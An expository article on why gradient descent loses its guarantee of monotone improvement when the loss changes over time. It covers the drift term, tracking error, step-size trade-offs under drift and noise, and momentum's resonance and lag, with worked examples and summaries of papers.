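# Why gradient descent loses its guarantee of steady improvement when the loss keeps changing

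## The guarantee for a fixed loss, and the term a changing loss adds

Gradient descent is a method for reducing a function's value by taking repeated steps downhill. Most of modern machine learning uses some version of it. The function is usually a loss, a number that measures how badly a model performs with its current parameters. Training a neural network means searching for parameters, often billions of them, that make the loss low.

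Gradient descent is guaranteed never to increase a fixed loss without sharp bends, as long as its steps are short enough. Many losses change, though. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to catch them. People who rate a chatbot's answers come to expect more, or something different. A robot that learned in summer has to work in winter. The same algorithm, with the same step size, can then circle without settling or keep getting worse for as long as it runs. The proof of the guarantee is only a few lines long, and a specific line fails when the loss changes.

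### One step on a fixed loss

Write x for the parameters and F(x) for the loss. The gradient ∇F(x) is the list of slopes of F, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and its length ‖∇F(x)‖ measures how steep the rise is. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇F(x_t)

The number η is the step size, which practitioners also call the learning rate.

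A gradient gives the slope of the loss at only one point, and the slope can change or even reverse during a step. Any guarantee of improvement therefore needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. The usual limit is L-smoothness, which means that moving the parameters by some distance never changes the gradient by more than L times that distance. For example, the one-dimensional loss ½x² has slope x, so L equals 1.

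The rest is a short calculation, which Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, sets out in full. Take a step d away from x. If the slope stayed constant on the way, F would change by exactly ∇F(x)·d. It does not stay constant, but after a fraction s of the way it has changed by at most Ls‖d‖. Adding up the possible error over the whole step gives at most ½L‖d‖², and so

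F(x + d) ≤ F(x) + ∇F(x)·d + (L/2)‖d‖².

Now let d be the gradient descent step, −η∇F(x_t). The middle term becomes −η‖∇F(x_t)‖², the last becomes (L/2)η²‖∇F(x_t)‖², and together they give

F(x_{t+1}) ≤ F(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(x_t)‖².

Textbooks use the name "descent lemma" for either of these inequalities; here it means the second. When η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step by at least η(1 − Lη/2) times the squared gradient norm, until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇F(x_t)‖²/(2L).

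The lemma guarantees monotone descent even if F has many valleys, but the descent may end in a poor valley or on a flat spot that is not a valley. The usual assumption for a stronger guarantee is strong convexity, a lower bound μ on how sharply the loss curves upward in every direction. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser, x*, and Weissmann shows that the distance ‖x_t − x*‖ shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With the best constant step size, the factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio L/μ. If the loss curves a hundred times more sharply in one direction than in another, each step removes about 2% of the remaining distance.

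### Large steps and noisy gradients

Two things can stop gradient descent from reducing the loss at every step even when the loss function is fixed, and they need to be distinguished from the effect of a changing loss function.

One is the step size η. On the loss ½λx² each step multiplies x by (1 − ηλ), so once η exceeds 2/λ the parameter jumps across the minimum and lands further away than it started. Neural network training does not avoid this region. Cohen and colleagues documented in 2021 that the sharpest curvature of the loss climbs during training until it reaches 2/η, and then hovers there. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) models this behavior. At that point the parameters bounce from side to side along the sharpest direction, but wide bounces reach regions where the loss curves less, which keeps the parameters from diverging. The loss no longer falls at every step, but it still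 falls on average. The climb in curvature also occurs in large networks. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) followed it through the whole pre-training of the language model OLMo-2, on 4 trillion tokens of text.

A temporary rise in the loss is not always a bad sign, either. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first but still lead to a lower validation loss at the end of the run, in language models of 22 million and 130 million parameters.

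Some losses have no single smoothness constant L that holds everywhere. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, point out that these include several standard losses, such as those of simple feed-forward networks with three or more layers. The curvature of |x|³, for example, grows without limit as x moves away from zero, so a step size that is safe near zero is unsafe further out. Starting from x = 10 with η = 0.1, gradient descent moves to −20 and then to 100. Patel and Berahas also construct fixed loss functions whose values diverge under gradient descent even with a schedule of ever-smaller steps. The descent lemma therefore applies only while a run stays inside a region where L holds.

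The other complication is noise. Computing the exact gradient would mean going through all the data at every step, so in practice each step uses a small random sample. This is stochastic gradient descent. Its ancestor is a 1951 procedure by Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, who wanted to find the input at which some unknown average response hits a target, given only noisy measurements of the response. If the sampled gradient is right on average and its variance is at most σ², the descent lemma turns into

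E[F(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ F(x_t) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F(x_t)‖² + (L/2)η²σ².

The left side is now an expectation, so an individual step may raise the loss. Even the average step may raise it when the gradient is so small that the noise term exceeds the descent term. But the noise term contains η², while the descent term is roughly proportional to η, so halving the step size cuts the noise term to a quarter and the descent term only to about half. Gradually shrinking the steps therefore removes the effect of the noise, provided that they do not shrink so fast that the parameters stall too early. The classical condition is that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

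### Letting the loss change

A training loss is an average over situations. Call each situation a context: an email to classify, a question to answer, a position in a game. At step t the contexts come from a distribution P_t, and an evaluator v_t scores what the model does with them. The evaluator may be a person, a written rubric or another model. The objective at step t is then

F_t(x) = the average, over contexts c from P_t, of ℓ(x, c; v_t),

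where ℓ is the loss that v_t assigns to the output of a model with parameters x in context c. In the fixed case P and v carry no index. Here they do, and so does F.

The question is whether the loss in force at the next step, F_{t+1}(x_{t+1}), is lower than the loss in force at this one. Add and subtract F_t(x_{t+1}), the old loss at the new parameters:

F_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − F_t(x_t) = [F_t(x_{t+1}) − F_t(x_t)] + [F_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − F_t(x_{t+1})].

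In the first bracket, only the parameters change, so the descent lemma applies as before. The second bracket is the drift, D_t, which is the change in the loss at fixed parameters. The update rule uses the gradient of F_t and no information about F_{t+1}, so the algorithm does not control D_t. The drift can be negative, which helps, but a proof cannot assume that it will be.

The loss in force is certain to fall when

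D_t < η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F_t(x_t)‖².

Far from a minimum, this is often easy to satisfy because the gradient is large enough to outweigh a modest drift. As training approaches a minimum, the right-hand side goes to zero, but the left-hand side need not. For the loss ½(x − a)² with η = 0.1, each step removes 19% of the current loss. If each change of the loss adds a fixed amount D, progress stops once the loss has fallen to about 5.3 times D, since 19% of that is D. A better algorithm could not avoid the problem entirely, because no step can lower F_t by more than the gap between F_t(x_t) and the lowest value of F_t. Once the drift exceeds that gap, the loss must go up.

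Noise and drift both dominate near a minimum, but reducing the step size η helps only with noise. At any given point x, the difference F_{t+1}(x) − F_t(x) does not contain η, so smaller steps leave it as large as before and reduce the progress that is supposed to outweigh it.

Several recent proofs consist of this split plus an assumption about D_t, and the assumption carries most of the weight. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple to Complex*, study networks that learn to solve differential equations. Their training procedure keeps changing the weight of different regions of the problem, from easy ones to hard ones, so the loss changes by design. Suppose the drifts over an infinite run add up to a finite total Ξ. Then the smallest squared gradient in the first K + 1 steps is at most

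2(F_0(x_0) − F_inf + Ξ)/(η(K + 1)),

where F_inf is a lower bound on all the losses. The drift has the same effect as starting the run from a point that is worse by Ξ, and with enough steps it washes out. A finite total is plausible for a curriculum that stops changing after a set fraction of the run. It is much less plausible for spammers. (The proof also covers only plain gradient descent on the full data, whereas the experiments used two other optimisers, Adam and L-BFGS.)

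Yang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for drift that never dies out. They assume that all the losses share the same lowest value and satisfy a relaxed version of strong convexity with constant μ. If every drift is at most ξ, they prove that the loss eventually comes within ξ/(ημ) of the lowest value, but not that it gets any closer.

With noisy gradients the same reasoning leads to a bound with three parts. Margapuri and Teber (2026), in *PRAXIS*, analyse a system in which one component chooses the training tasks while another learns from them. Averaged over T steps of size η, the expected squared gradient is at most

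2(F_0(x_0) − F_min)/(ηT) + ηLσ² + (2/(ηT)) Σ δ_t,

where F_min is again a lower bound on the losses, and δ_t is the expected value of the largest change in the loss, at any parameters, between steps t and t + 1. The first part fades as T grows. The second is the cost of noise and calls for small steps. If the loss changes by the same amount δ every time, the third part equals 2δ/η and calls for large ones. The best compromise is η = √(2δ/(Lσ²)), if smoothness allows a step that large, and it leaves a remainder of 2√(2δLσ²) however long the run continues. Margapuri and Teber add a caution about their own result: a small average gradient does not prove that the parameters are following a moving minimiser.

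### Two evaluators who disagree

The smallest example has one parameter, x, and two evaluators who take turns. Evaluator A wants x = 1 and evaluator B wants x = −1. Each scores the model by half the squared distance to the preferred value, so L = μ = 1, and any step size below 2 satisfies the descent lemma's condition. With a step size of η = 0.1, each update moves x a tenth of the way towards the value preferred by whoever is judging.

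Starting from 0, with A first, the parameter goes to 0.1, then −0.01, then 0.091, then about −0.018. It soon settles into alternating between −0.053 and +0.053. The exact amplitude is η/(2 − η), or 0.1/1.9.

| Moment | x | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A about to take a turn | −0.053 | 0.554 | 0.449 |
| A done, B about to take a turn | +0.053 | 0.449 | 0.554 |

When A is in force, the loss starts at 0.554. The step lowers it to 0.449, a drop of 0.105, which is exactly the decrease the descent lemma guarantees for this loss. The loss then switches to B, and its value at the same parameter is 0.554 again, so the drift of +0.105 cancels the step. B's step lowers the loss to 0.449, A returns, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Every update lowers the loss in force at the time, but the sequence makes no overall progress.

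The learner also does worse than a parameter fixed at 0, which would have a loss of 0.5 at every turn under either loss, whereas the learner starts every turn with a loss of 0.554. Researchers later replaced guarantees of step-by-step descent with regret bounds, which use this kind of comparison between a run and the best fixed choice in hindsight. The bound of Yang and colleagues applies here because both losses have a minimum of 0. With a drift of 0.105, it gives a ceiling of about 1.05, roughly twice the true figure. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the factor 1 − Lη/2, which is 0.95 here, with ½.

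Larger steps increase the loss at the start of each turn, which is 2/(2 − η)². With η = 1, the parameter jumps to the value that minimizes the current evaluator's loss, but the other evaluator judges it next, so the loss is 2 at the start of every turn. With η = 1.9, still inside the limit for a fixed loss, the parameter swings between −19 and 19. Each step lowers the current evaluator's loss from 200 to 162, as the lemma guarantees, but the loss at the start of each turn is four hundred times what it would be if the parameter had stayed at 0.

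Following the current evaluator can still reduce the average loss. Suppose η is 0.1 again, but each evaluator judges for a hundred turns before the next takes over. The parameter gets almost all the way to 1, and then almost all the way to −1. At every handover the loss jumps from nearly 0 to 2, a much larger failure of monotone descent than before. Yet the average loss per turn is only about 0.105, a fifth of the loss from staying at 0. Whether following a changing loss is better than staying put depends on how long each version of the loss lasts, which a learner cannot determine from the gradient.

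### What could be monotone

"The model gets better at every step" can refer to at least three different quantities, and a changing loss affects each of them differently.

The current loss, F_t(x_t), is the quantity in the split above and usually the one engineers monitor. It depends on both the quality of the model and the difficulty of the current objective. If an evaluator becomes more lenient, the current loss falls even though the model has not improved. Adding 1 to the loss at every point raises it without changing the gradient or the minimiser.

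A fixed reference loss avoids this. Choose one distribution of contexts and one evaluator, call the resulting loss R(x), and measure every version of the model on it. R never drifts. But the steps follow the gradient of F_t, not of R, and the inequality behind the descent lemma now gives

R(x_{t+1}) ≤ R(x_t) − η∇R(x_t)·∇F_t(x_t) + (L/2)η²‖∇F_t(x_t)‖².

R is sure to fall only if the two gradients point in sufficiently similar directions. When they conflict, learning the current task worsens performance on the reference. In the two-evaluator example, a natural choice for R is the average of the two losses, ½(x² + 1). A run that starts at x = 0 ends with R at 0.501, up from 0.5.

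Sometimes the current loss stays within constant factors of the reference loss. Yang and colleagues prove that their reweighted loss on the differential equation is always between c₋ and c₊ times the unweighted loss, where c₋ and c₊ are constants, so driving the reweighted loss to zero also drives the unweighted loss to zero. But a step that lowers the reweighted loss may still raise the unweighted loss by a factor of up to c₊/c₋.

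Of the three measures, the distance to the minimiser of the current loss makes sense only if there is a single minimiser, as under strong convexity. A step shortens this distance, and then the minimiser moves. In the example, the step reduces the distance from 1.053 to 0.947, and the move increases it back to 1.053. Bounds on this distance, known as the tracking error, are the oldest substitute for monotone descent. Under steady drift, they level off at a positive value. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) derives such a bound for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size.

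### What makes the loss move

The drift term has the same form whatever causes it, but the causes call for different remedies.

Some drift has causes outside the model, such as changing seasons, an aging sensor, or new slang. The sequence F_1, F_2, … is then independent of the parameters, so it may be possible to measure how fast it changes. Smaller steps do not reduce this drift, and because the same amount of learning then takes longer, the loss has more time to change.

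In other cases the loss moves because the learner did. Spammers adapt to the filter in use, an opponent in a game answers the latest strategy, and applicants for a loan adjust what they report to the lender's scoring model. Suppose that the response is proportionate, so that the loss at any point changes by at most C times the distance the parameters have just moved. The drift is then at most Cη‖∇F_t(x_t)‖. This does shrink with the step size, which looks like good news, but the progress from the step shrinks just as fast. Comparing the two, the loss is sure to fall only if

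(1 − Lη/2)‖∇F_t(x_t)‖ > C.

Once the gradient is smaller than C, no choice of η restores the guarantee. A reactive environment may still have a resting point, where the model is already the best response to the data it produces.

The last source is a change of evaluator. The contexts stay as they were, and the same output in the same context earns a different score, because the raters have new instructions, or a newly trained reward model has replaced the old one. The example with A and B is a pure case. Margapuri and Teber separate this source from movement in the data explicitly. In the notation used here, their bound is

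|D_t| ≤ M‖P_{t+1} − P_t‖₁ + a_t.

M is the largest value the loss can take, the norm adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the contexts, and a_t is the largest change in the score of any one context at fixed parameters. Keeping the data steady controls only the first term.

Their experiments suggest that watching only the incoming data can miss a large change in the loss function. Part of the loss in their system is a penalty for disagreeing with a set of simple labelling rules, and the rules' weights change during training. In a graph-reasoning task, the distribution of training problems moved less from step to step than in either of the other two domains. Meanwhile, the largest weight on any single rule rose from 0.164 to 0.964, so by the end one rule supplied nearly all of the penalty. The training loss in that task fell from 0.617 to a low of 0.361, then finished at 0.421. Sampling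 noise or the shifting penalty could equally explain the late rise, and the published figures do not separate them.

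## Tracking a minimum that drifts, from 1965

Robbins and Monro's procedure, which belongs to a class statisticians call stochastic approximation, searches for a fixed target. In *A Dynamic Stochastic Approximation Method*, Dupač (1965) studied a target that moves during the search. There is then no final answer to converge to, so the aim is to stay close to the target.

Engineers faced the same problem with adaptive filters. The least mean squares (LMS) filter multiplies the latest samples of a signal by weights and adds up the results, for example to cancel the echo on a telephone line. After each sample, it compares its output with the desired one and moves the weights a small step down the gradient of the squared error. LMS is a form of stochastic gradient descent. For signals with constant statistics, Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976), in *Stationary and nonstationary learning characteristics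 of the LMS adaptive filter*, describe the average squared error as a paraboloid with a single fixed minimum. If the telephone line changes, the paraboloid and its minimum move.

Solo (2019) credits the 1976 paper with the field's two basic performance measures, the spread of the errors in the weights and the average squared error of the output. Both describe how well a filter does while it runs, even if its weights never converge. Even when the minimum is fixed, noise keeps the weights of an LMS filter "hovering" around it, in Solo's word.

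### Why shrinking steps lose the target

For a fixed loss with noisy gradients, the classical advice is to shrink the step size towards zero. With the loss ½(x − a_t)², whose minimiser is a_t, and a step size of 1/t at step t, x is exactly the average of all the minimisers so far. If the minimiser is fixed and each gradient is noisy, averaging is the standard statistical choice because the noise cancels.

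If the minimiser instead moves by δ = 0.01 at every step, then after 1,000 steps it has travelled a distance of 10, while the average of its past positions is at 5. The average lags because it includes old measurements, which made it precise when the minimiser was fixed. The loss is 12.5 and grows with the square of time.

Other schedules that shrink to zero also fail, though more slowly. If the distance to the minimiser stayed below some limit M, each step would cover at most η_t·M. This eventually falls below δ, after which the minimiser moves away faster than the parameter can follow. So under steady drift, the distance has no upper limit.

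### The lag

With a constant step size the distance does level off. Let e_t = a_t − x_t be the gap just before step t. The step removes a fraction η of the gap, and then the minimiser moves on by δ:

e_{t+1} = (1 − η)e_t + δ.

The gap stops changing at the lag, e = δ/η, where each step removes exactly as much as the drift adds. If the loss has curvature μ instead of 1, the lag is δ/(ημ).

With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the lag is 0.1. A learner that starts at the minimum has a gap of 0.065 after ten steps, and the gap is within 1% of 0.1 after 44. Meanwhile the current loss climbs from 0 towards 0.005, rising at each step even though every update lowers the loss it acts on. Once the lag has settled, each update reduces the loss from 0.005 to 0.00405, and the minimiser's next move raises it back to 0.005.

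The lag can be much worse when there are many parameters. The steepest direction of the loss limits η to 2/L, while the lag along the flattest direction is δ/(ημ), so that lag is at least κδ/2, where κ is again L/μ. If κ is 100 and the minimiser drifts along the flattest direction, the parameters trail at least 50 moves behind, even with the best step size.

### Drift and noise together

The lag calls for large steps and noise for small ones. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a bound that separates the two effects. They assume that every loss is μ-strongly convex and L-smooth, that the gradient noise has variance at most σ², and that the expected squared movement of the minimiser per step is at most Δ². For a constant η of at most 1/(2L), they show that

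E‖x_t − x_t*‖² ≲ (1 − μη)^t ‖x_0 − x_0*‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))².

The symbol ≲ means at most, up to a constant factor that does not depend on the problem. The first term is the remaining initial error, which fades exponentially. The noise term ησ²/μ grows with the step size. The drift term is the square of the lag, with Δ in place of δ. The noise and drift terms do not fade with time, so the tracking error has a floor.

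Setting the derivative of the floor to zero gives the best step size,

η* = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^{1/3},

or 1/(2L) if that is smaller. For example, take μ = L = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01:

| Step size η | Noise term | Drift term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 0.058 (best) | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.0004 | 0.500 |

Making the step size too small raises the floor more than making it too large by the same factor. A step size about six times too small raises the floor more than elevenfold, while one eight or nine times too large raises it less than sixfold, because the drift term grows with the square of 1/η and the noise term grows only in proportion to η. An engineer who is unsure how fast the minimiser moves is therefore safer choosing a larger step, within the smoothness limit.

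At the best step size, the floor is proportional to (Δσ²/μ²)^{2/3}, so halving the speed of the drift lowers the squared error by only about 37%. If Δ/σ exceeds √(μ/(16L³)), which is 0.25 in this example, the formula gives a step larger than the bound permits. The best step size is then the largest one allowed and no longer depends on the noise.

A constant step of η* reaches the floor slowly because it is small from the start, when the error is large and noise hardly matters. Cutler and colleagues show that when drift is weak relative to noise, a decaying schedule does better than the constant step engineers usually recommend for drifting problems, provided that it decays to η* and not to zero. The schedule starts with a large step size, holds it for a while, then moves it halfway towards η*, and repeats. In the example above, the step sizes would be 0.5, 0.28, 0.17, 0.11 and so on.

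Let 𝓔 be the floor and D the initial squared distance. Up to constant factors, a constant step size takes (σ²/(μ²𝓔))·log(D/𝓔) steps to come close to the floor, while the decaying schedule takes (L/μ)·log(D/𝓔) + σ²/(μ²𝓔). The schedule's formula has log(D/𝓔) and σ²/(μ²𝓔) in separate terms that are added rather than multiplied together. With D = 100 in the example, the formulas give about 80 steps for the constant step size and 18 for the schedule.

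These bounds hold on average over many runs, which is of little help to someone who can run the system only once, on a drift that will never repeat. Cutler and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for single runs. If extreme values are rare enough in both the noise and the drift, the squared error at the end of the schedule is at most of order 𝓔·log(1/p) with probability at least 1 − p.

### Larger learning rates, and when to raise them

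A single Δ describes steady drift. Real drift often comes in bursts, which suggests changing the step size as the drift changes. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, derive such a schedule for linear regression with d parameters, in which an adversary moves the correct parameters over time. Their formula is

η_t = min( vB/((d + 1)v + σ²d), η_max ).

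B is the number of examples in each batch, and v is a running estimate of the squared tracking error, which increases when the target shifts and decreases as the learner catches up. If v is large compared with the noise, the formula gives large steps. If v is small, the gradient is mostly noise, and the step shrinks with v.

In one simulation, the target jumps every 40 steps and stays still between jumps. The step size returns to its maximum at each jump and then falls. When the target never moves, the same formula reduces the step size in proportion to 1/t, the classical schedule. For general convex losses, Fahrbach and colleagues choose step sizes by minimising an upper bound on the total excess loss over the moving minimiser. These step sizes also rise with the amount of shift.

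A smooth path doesn't necessarily mean good tracking. In another of their simulations, the target moves along a spiral and jumps every 100 steps, while learners with constant step sizes of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 follow it. The learner with the largest step size has by far the most erratic path but the lowest total excess loss, because it catches up fastest after each jump.

Fahrbach and colleagues also trained a small neural network with the Adam optimiser to classify a simulated stream of mouse pancreatic cells whose mixture changed three times. An initial learning rate of 0.01 gave lower total excess loss than 0.001, 0.003 or 0.03, and training diverged at 0.1. Restarting Adam at each change, which temporarily enlarges its steps, reduced the total further. The experimenters knew when the mixture changed, but for cases where nobody knows, they propose estimating the drift from how far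 the model has recently moved. Noise also moves the model, so this estimate can be positive when the target is still.

### Removing the lag with a model of the drift

In the one-parameter example, gradient descent stays 0.1 behind the minimiser forever, even though the minimiser moves by the same amount every time. An algorithm that also kept a running estimate of the minimiser's velocity, and added it to each step, could eliminate this lag.

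Van Scoy and Bianchin (2025), in *Temporal Variabilities Limit Convergence Rates in Gradient-Based Online Optimization*, study the price of doing this. They consider quadratic losses whose curvature stays fixed while the minimiser moves, without noise, according to a known kind of rule. The rule may be a steady drift, a sinusoid or some other pattern that a linear recurrence generates. The algorithm must contain a model of that pattern in order to track it exactly. For the simplest algorithms that do, no choice of parameters can guarantee that the error shrinks by a better factor per step than

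((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))^{1/n},

where n is the number of modes in the pattern. A fixed minimiser has n = 1, which gives the classical rate. A steady drift has n = 2, because both position and velocity matter. With κ = 100, the guaranteed 2% per step for a fixed minimiser shrinks to at most about 1% for a steady drift and 0.5% for a pattern with four modes.

The speed of the drift does not appear in the formula. A slow but intricate movement is harder to learn than a fast, simple one, contrary to the common intuition that a slow enough drift is nearly as easy as no drift. The result helps little when the drift has no regular pattern, because an algorithm without a model of the movement can still reach only a neighbourhood of the minimiser.

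### Momentum when only the inputs shift

Momentum also carries information from past gradients forward, but without a model of the drift. The algorithm keeps a velocity v and updates it before it moves:

v_{t+1} = βv_t − η∇F_t(x_t), x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.

The momentum parameter β is between 0 and 1, commonly 0.9. On a fixed loss, momentum can speed up training considerably, because gradients that keep pointing the same way add up.

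Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues (2022), in *Resonance in Weight Space*, found that momentum can fail even when the minimum does not move. They study linear regression under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes over time but the correct parameters x*, which minimise every loss, do not. The drift term in the tracking bound is therefore zero, and only the curvature of the loss changes. The curvature is the matrix B = 2E[zzᵀ], where z is the vector of inputs, so it depends on which inputs are common at the time.

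For small steps, they show, momentum approximately follows the equation

x″(s) + ((1 − β)/√η)·x′(s) + B(s)(x(s) − x*) = 0,

where each update advances the time s by √η. A mass on a spring obeys the same equation. B(s) is the stiffness of the spring, and (1 − β)/√η is the friction. With constant stiffness the mass swings back and forth until friction brings it to rest. If the stiffness itself varies at the right frequency, each variation can add more energy than friction removes. Physicists call this parametric resonance. A child standing on a swing uses it by crouching and rising at the right moments.

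When the inputs repeat with period T, the position x − x* and the velocity x′ can be tracked as one vector. Because the equation is linear, a fixed matrix ψ(T) maps this vector from the start of any period to the start of the next. The spectral radius ρ of ψ(T) is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The parameters converge to x* from any starting point if ρ is below 1, and diverge exponentially from almost every starting point if ρ is above 1.

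The same test works directly on the algorithm, with no differential equation, in a small example. Take the loss ½λ_t x², whose minimiser is always 0. Let the curvature λ_t be 15 for two steps, then 1 for two steps, and so on, as it would be in a regression with one input whose average square alternates between 15 and 1. Set η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. With either curvature held fixed, these settings converge. When the curvatures alternate, they do not:

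| Step | Plain gradient descent, x | Momentum 0.9, x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.203 | −1.76 |
| 8 | 0.041 | 3.26 |
| 12 | 0.008 | −6.06 |

During the two steep steps, the gradient pushes the parameter past the minimum and builds up velocity. The gradient in the next two steps is too weak to stop it, so the parameter coasts outwards and the next steep phase begins from further away. The product of the four update matrices has a spectral radius of 1.87, so the distance grows by that factor in each cycle. By step 40 the parameter is nearly 500 from the minimum, although the minimum has stayed fixed. With β = 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.25 and the method converges. The threshold for divergence is a β between 0.7 and 0.75.

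Plain gradient descent cannot diverge in this way. If every curvature λ lies between 0 and L and η is at most 2/L, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, which is at most 1 in absolute value. The distance to the shared minimiser therefore never grows, whatever order the losses arrive in. But the loss at the current parameter can still rise. In the example, it jumps fifteenfold whenever the steep phase returns, even with plain gradient descent.

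### How far the resonance extends

Banman and colleagues first tested their prediction on a regression with two weights, in which the average input followed a sine wave. Across the periods and momentum values they tried, the line ρ = 1 closely matched the border between runs that converged and runs that diverged. They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time. The regions of divergence stayed almost the same when they replaced the sine wave with an irregular signal concentrated around the same frequency. Noisier gradients weakened the resonance without removing it. A regression whose average input jumped to a new random value at regular intervals also diverged, in some cases to distances of order 10^19. This effect was stronger with more inputs or larger jumps.

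The damage was milder outside linear regression with momentum. Adam did not diverge, but it converged less well at some switching intervals than others. A neural network trained with momentum did not diverge either, but its test loss peaked when the inputs switched every 5 to 40 steps. In this task, a loss above 0.3 meant a very poor fit, and a loss below 0.05 meant a good one.

Reducing the momentum from 0.95 to 0.85 eliminated the resonance in the four settings where Banman and colleagues tried it. Smaller steps also help, because they increase the friction (1 − β)/√η, but they would increase the lag if the minimiser were moving. Shuffling the data removes the periodic shift altogether, but a system that learns from a live stream cannot shuffle data that have not arrived. All of these experiments used synthetic data, so they do not show how often real data contain the frequencies that cause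 resonance.

Some momentum methods do have guarantees when the loss keeps changing. In *On the stability of gradient descent with second order dynamics*, Gibson, Acharya and colleagues analyse a relative of Nesterov's accelerated method, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current parameters. They assume that the losses are convex and share a minimiser, and that the algorithm scales each step to the smoothness of the current loss. With suitable hyperparameters, the gap between the current loss and its minimum goes to zero. If the minimiser jumps a finite number of times, the parameters remain bounded and converge again after the last jump.

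The scaling matters even without momentum. In their simulation, a parameter that controls the sharpness of the loss suddenly doubles, and both gradient descent and Nesterov's method become unstable with step sizes chosen for the old loss. The guarantee above for plain gradient descent also requires an L large enough for every future loss.

### Momentum when the minimum moves

If the minimiser itself moves, old gradients point towards where it used to be. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells extend the three-part tracking bound to momentum. Up to constants, the expected squared tracking error is at most

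e^{−ημt/(1−β)}·‖x_0 − x_0*‖²/(1 − β)² + (2 + β)²Δ²/(ημ)² + ησ²/(μ(1 − β)),

provided that η ≤ μ(1 − β)²/(4L²).

The abstract describes a penalty on drift that grows without limit as β approaches 1. In the bound, this penalty comes almost entirely from the condition on the step size η. For a fixed η, moving β from 0 to 1 raises the drift term by a factor of only 9/4. But raising β from 0 to 0.9 makes the largest permitted η a hundred times smaller, and at that step size the drift term is more than ten thousand times larger. The noise term also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.9.

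In the one-parameter example with steady drift, momentum shortens the lag from δ/η to δ(1 − β)/η. With δ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the lag falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Momentum behaves here like plain gradient descent with a larger step size, η/(1 − β), so it tracks the minimum more closely but also amplifies noise.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells also prove a lower bound for the worst case among all sequences of losses whose gradients change by a given total amount. They show that after each abrupt change, momentum must stay misaligned with the new minimiser for a number of steps of order κ/(1 − β). With κ = 100, this is of order 1,000 steps for β = 0.9 and 10,000 for β = 0.99. When the drift is spread evenly over the run, the total excess loss includes a factor of (1 − β)^{−2/3}, or about 4.6 at β = 0.9 and 22 at β = 0.99. Their upper bound contains the same factor, which a sharper analysis of the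 same methods could not remove.

Whether this delay is unavoidable depends on which step sizes are allowed. The lower bound covers only constant step sizes up to a fixed multiple of (1 − β)²/L. With steps that small, momentum closes only a fraction of order (1 − β)/κ of the gap per update, which causes the long delay. On a single fixed quadratic, momentum is stable with far larger steps, up to 2(1 + β)/L. A theory of changing losses cannot simply allow all of these steps, because momentum diverges in the resonance example with a step size of 0.1, which is well inside the limit for each fixed loss but about 9,000 times the limit in the tracking bound. The largest safe step size for a given kind of change probably lies between the two limits, but neither analysis is enough to locate it.

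The experiments in the paper go beyond the theory's limit on purpose, with step sizes that practitioners would use. In the main one, the minimiser of a quadratic with 100 parameters takes a random step of length 0.01 after each update, for 5,000 updates. The mean squared tracking errors include these:

| η | β | Noise variance | Plain SGD | Standard momentum | Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
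| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.036 | 0.342 | 0.349 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.230 | 2.358 | 2.247 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.288 | 0.504 | 0.523 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 5.172 | 2.596 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.286 | 40.666 | 21.376 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 4.110 | 401.372 | 38.317 |

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had the lowest error in 31 of the 36 combinations tested. Sahu, Hogan and Wells attribute momentum's higher error mainly to lag, but at the largest step size, noise explains the results better. When the noise variance rises eightfold, the error of standard momentum with β = 0.9 also rises about eightfold, whereas error from lagging behind a drifting minimum would not. With a noise variance of 0.1, standard momentum has about 2, 10, 19 and 100 times the error of plain SGD for β = 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. These ratios are close to 1/(1 − β), the factor by which momentum increases the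 noise term.

### When memory of past gradients still helps

All five combinations in which momentum won used the smallest step size, 0.01, and three of them used β = 0.5. Plain SGD moves slowly at this step size, and momentum of 0.5 roughly doubles the effective step. With the lowest noise, plain SGD at η = 0.05 did even better, with an error of 0.288 against 0.342 for momentum. With more noise, momentum at η = 0.01 and β = 0.5 beat plain SGD at all three step sizes tested, but none of these was 0.02, momentum's effective step size. The comparison therefore cannot separate a benefit of averaging from a benefit of a better step size.

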